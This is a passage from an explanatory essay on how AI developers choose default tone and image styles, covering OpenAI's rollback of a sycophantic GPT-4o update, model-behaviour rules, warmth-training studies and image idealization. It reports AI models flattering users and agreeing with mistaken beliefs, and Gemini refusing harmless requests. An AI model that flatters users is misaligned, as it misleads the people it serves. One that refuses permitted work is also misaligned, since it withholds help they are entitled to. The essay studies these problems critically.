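sober: 1 − 0.6*v*

flattering: 0.6 + 0.4*v*

The sober reply scores higher when *v* is below 0.4. At 0.3 it scores 0.82 against 0.72, and at 0.5 it scores 0.70 against 0.80. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but the example shows how a model's character can change even when no single signal has changed much.

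Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the positive results. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that this decision was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the older version, which took about a day.

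OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also argued that a single default cannot suit 500 million weekly users, and announced that users would be able to choose from several personalities.

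### Rules and settings for tone

OpenAI describes how it intends its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In October 2025 it added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if a user sees it as a companion, and gives examples about loneliness, closeness and relationship advice. Under a separate change that month, models should acknowledge distressed users' feelings without reinforcing baseless beliefs. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, and clarified in August 2026 which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers.

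The rules differ in how easily others can override them. The section on real-world ties is at the highest level, so a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models cannot switch it off. The rule against sycophancy ranked lower in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it at "user level", which suggests that users could ask for flattery.

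Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also discourages flattery and building engagement or reliance that doesn't serve the user. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The man with the companion app might then get sympathy and a question about who else he could talk to. But such documents describe how developers intend models to behave, and Anthropic's own grader still found sycophancy in a quarter of conversations about relationships from the spring after the constitution was published.

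ChatGPT users can also adjust the tone themselves by selecting a base style and tuning characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. Users who keep the default settings get the tone OpenAI currently considers best, which can change quickly. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational, and less than three weeks later it made the model's responses more measured and grounded.

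Training a model to sound warmer can also change the content of its answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to give warmer replies and compared them with the originals. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical questions and resisting conspiracy theories. They also agreed with users' mistaken beliefs more often, especially when users said they were sad. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem.

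Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style made little difference, but they changed only the wording of the advice. Training a model to be warmer can also change the content, so developers who offer a warmth setting need to test accuracy at each level, including with users who are upset.

### Whether changing a default helps users

In these documents, none of the companies reports whether users were better off after a default changed. Google explains why it turned retouching off but gives no figures on how Pixel owners felt about their faces afterwards. TikTok's announcement came before its age limits took effect. OpenAI describes what the GPT-4o update did and how the company removed it, but not whether more people quit their jobs or argued with others that weekend.

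Experiments that assign people to different versions of a system are the closest substitute for studies of default settings. The three-week trial of affirming AI and the body-size experiments by Bould and colleagues suggest that a less idealized default could help. However, participants had to use the version they were given, whereas customers can change a setting or leave.

Large developers could find out easily, since they already compare versions on small groups of users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% level, each group needs about this many people:

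*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires 400 people per group, and detecting one of 0.05 requires 6,400. Choosing what to measure is harder. Thumbs-up ratings and repeat visits would have favoured the GPT-4o update. A better test would survey consenting users over several months about their friendships, how they see their own bodies, or what became of their plans.

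### Four policies for two requests

Without such tests, developers have to reason about what each default would do. The table shows how four possible policies would handle a request for an image and a message that isn't a request.

| Policy | "A photo of a woman at the gym" | "I am quitting to write a novel" |
|---|---|---|
| Match the real range | Women drawn as if at random from those who use gyms | What tends to happen to people who do this, good and bad |
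| Show a deliberately wide range | Women who differ in age, size and disability every time | Several reactions, from delight to alarm, with reasons |
| Ask the user | A question about the kind of woman and picture | A question about whether she has resigned and what help she wants |
| Idealize only on request | An ordinary woman, or a glamorous one if the user says so | Plain interest in the book, and a pep talk if she wants one |

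Suppose that a tenth of women at gyms are over 60. If a generator matches the real range of women at gyms and returns four pictures at a time, only 34% of sets will include a woman over 60 (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). This default suits someone illustrating an article about gyms, and it gives viewers an accurate impression over many sets. It may annoy an advertiser who wanted an athlete, but the advertiser can fix that by adding "athletic" to the prompt.

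A deliberately wide range could put a woman over 60 in every set. Each user would then have some variety to choose from, which would help a gym that wants to attract older customers but annoy a designer who wanted four versions of one idea. Women over 60 would also make up a quarter of the women shown, so someone who relied on the pictures would overestimate how common they are at real gyms, which is a milder version of Gemini's problem.

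Asking avoids guesswork but takes everyone's time. If the best default would be wrong for a share *m* of users, a wrong result costs each of them *c*, and the question costs everyone *q*, asking is worthwhile when:

*m* × *c* > *q*

If redoing a picture takes 30 seconds and answering a question about preferences takes 5, the developer should ask only when the default would be wrong for more than one user in six. Midjourney's saved settings reduce the time spent answering because a user can answer once for all future pictures.

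A policy of idealizing only on request doesn't specify what users get when they don't ask for it. A generator could follow this policy and still show the same plain forty-year-old woman every time, so developers need to combine it with one of the other policies.

Idealizing only on request also produces fewer ideal pictures than offering users a menu. Suppose that an ordinary picture scores 50 for attractiveness and an idealized one 65. If 60% of users would choose the ideal from a menu, but only 10% would think to type a request for it, the average picture would score 59 with the menu and 51.5 without it. In the reference-point formula, a viewer who gives pictures a weight of 0.3 would raise her standard by 2.7 points with the menu and about 0.5 without it. For most pictures, matching the real range by default and idealizing on request seems best.

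Unlike a picture of one woman, a reply to the message about the novel can describe a range of outcomes. A realistic reply might be that some people finish and sell their novels, many don't, and nobody has good figures for people in the writer's situation. This helps if she is still deciding whether to leave her job. If she has already left with two years of savings, it comes too late for that decision and spoils her evening.

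Her goal also matters. Kazeev and Phan argue that the user's own goal should determine the outcome by which to judge an AI system's advice. If she wants to make a living from her writing, sales figures are relevant. If she wants to finish one book before she turns fifty, her savings and daily routine matter more.

A reply meant to cover a wide range of reactions could describe how a delighted friend, a worried parent and a literary agent might each respond. This might help someone who is torn, but it would be long, and giving each reaction equal space might make all the outcomes look equally likely.

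For this message, asking is probably best, even if the answer rarely changes the reply, because a wrong guess could cost her a salary. The chatbot could congratulate her in a sentence, then ask whether she has handed in her notice and whether she wants help with a plan or a second opinion. Some people will find even this discouraging. Others will choose encouragement when they need a second opinion. If she did, a chatbot that follows the honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution would still have to mention, for example, that she will lose her health insurance.

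If a chatbot idealizes only on request, it responds to a user who mentions her novel by asking what the novel is about, and doesn't call her brave. Users who were hoping for excitement may find this cold, but they can still ask for a pep talk.

### Objections to less idealized defaults

Many users prefer idealized outputs. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot, and OpenAI's testers liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. Developers have good reason to consider these preferences, since people use these systems for their own purposes. But a default also affects users like the other 45.4%. A preference formed after a few messages also may not last, as OpenAI concluded when it withdrew the update.

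Guo and colleagues cite the developers of the image generator Flux Krea, who argue that averaging people's tastes produces a compromise that makes nobody happy. They also describe "reversed alignment", in which users gradually adapt to the taste that developers have built into a system. If that happens, the default creates part of the demand for idealized pictures. A developer could test this by giving some new users a plainer default for a few months and then offering them both styles.

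Critics can also object that no neutral standard exists. The range of women at a gym depends on the country, the time of day and whether the gym offers powerlifting or water aerobics. Guo and colleagues note that work on demographic fairness usually aims for a fixed target, such as equal shares of each group, but that aesthetics has no correct distribution. Even a phone camera with face retouching turned off isn't perfectly neutral, since lenses and lighting change how faces look.

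This is a good reason for a developer to state which reference it has chosen, but some defaults are still more defensible than others. Women over 40, who were missing from the audit by Thibodeau and colleagues, belong to any plausible reference group for an unspecified woman. A developer can correct defaults that are wrong by every reasonable standard and leave the rest to users' settings.

Sculptors and painters have idealized bodies for thousands of years, and few people would want a generator to refuse a request for a flawless Venus. But artists have also made deliberately ugly or unsettling work. Guo and colleagues mention Dadaism, which used ugliness to confront the horror of the First World War. They also scored about 10,000 real paintings with the reward model HPSv3, and the average of 5.86 would have ranked tenth out of 12 on a leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. A system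 trained to score well on such a model therefore favors a narrower range of images than artists have made. A plainer default lets users decide when to idealize, as artists do.

The commercial objection is harder to answer, because users can switch to a competitor if one company makes its pictures plainer or its chatbot less flattering. Models that generate attractive faces may also rank higher on leaderboards. Kazeev and Phan concede that people who want a sales pitch will stop using an assistant that scolds them for asking. They suggest that developers hold their systems to a higher standard of honesty than society's while keeping them useful. For example, an assistant could write the pitch but refuse to invent a customer's testimonial.

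Changing a default can do good even if the developer loses some users. If a tenth leave, the rest still get the new default. But those who leave may be the most attached to flattery, and they may end up with a worse product. Companies can reduce this risk by acting together. Google shared its research with partners and pointed out that Snapchat's camera also starts without a filter. Rules that apply to all companies would reduce the risk further, especially for children.

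Finally, a default can patronize people. Gemini did this when it refused harmless requests as if they were suspicious. A woman who has planned her novel for ten years doesn't need a lecture on the odds either. Exaggerating the odds against her would be worse, since it would deceive her for her own good. Kazeev and Phan call such paternalism the mirror image of sycophancy.

How patronizing a default is depends largely on whether users can see and change it. Pixel owners can turn retouching on, so Google's decision to leave it off by default restricts them little. TikTok's limits remove a choice, which is easier to justify for a thirteen-year-old than for an adult. Idealized defaults can be patronizing too, because a manufacturer that smooths phone owners' skin without asking has decided for them how their faces should look.
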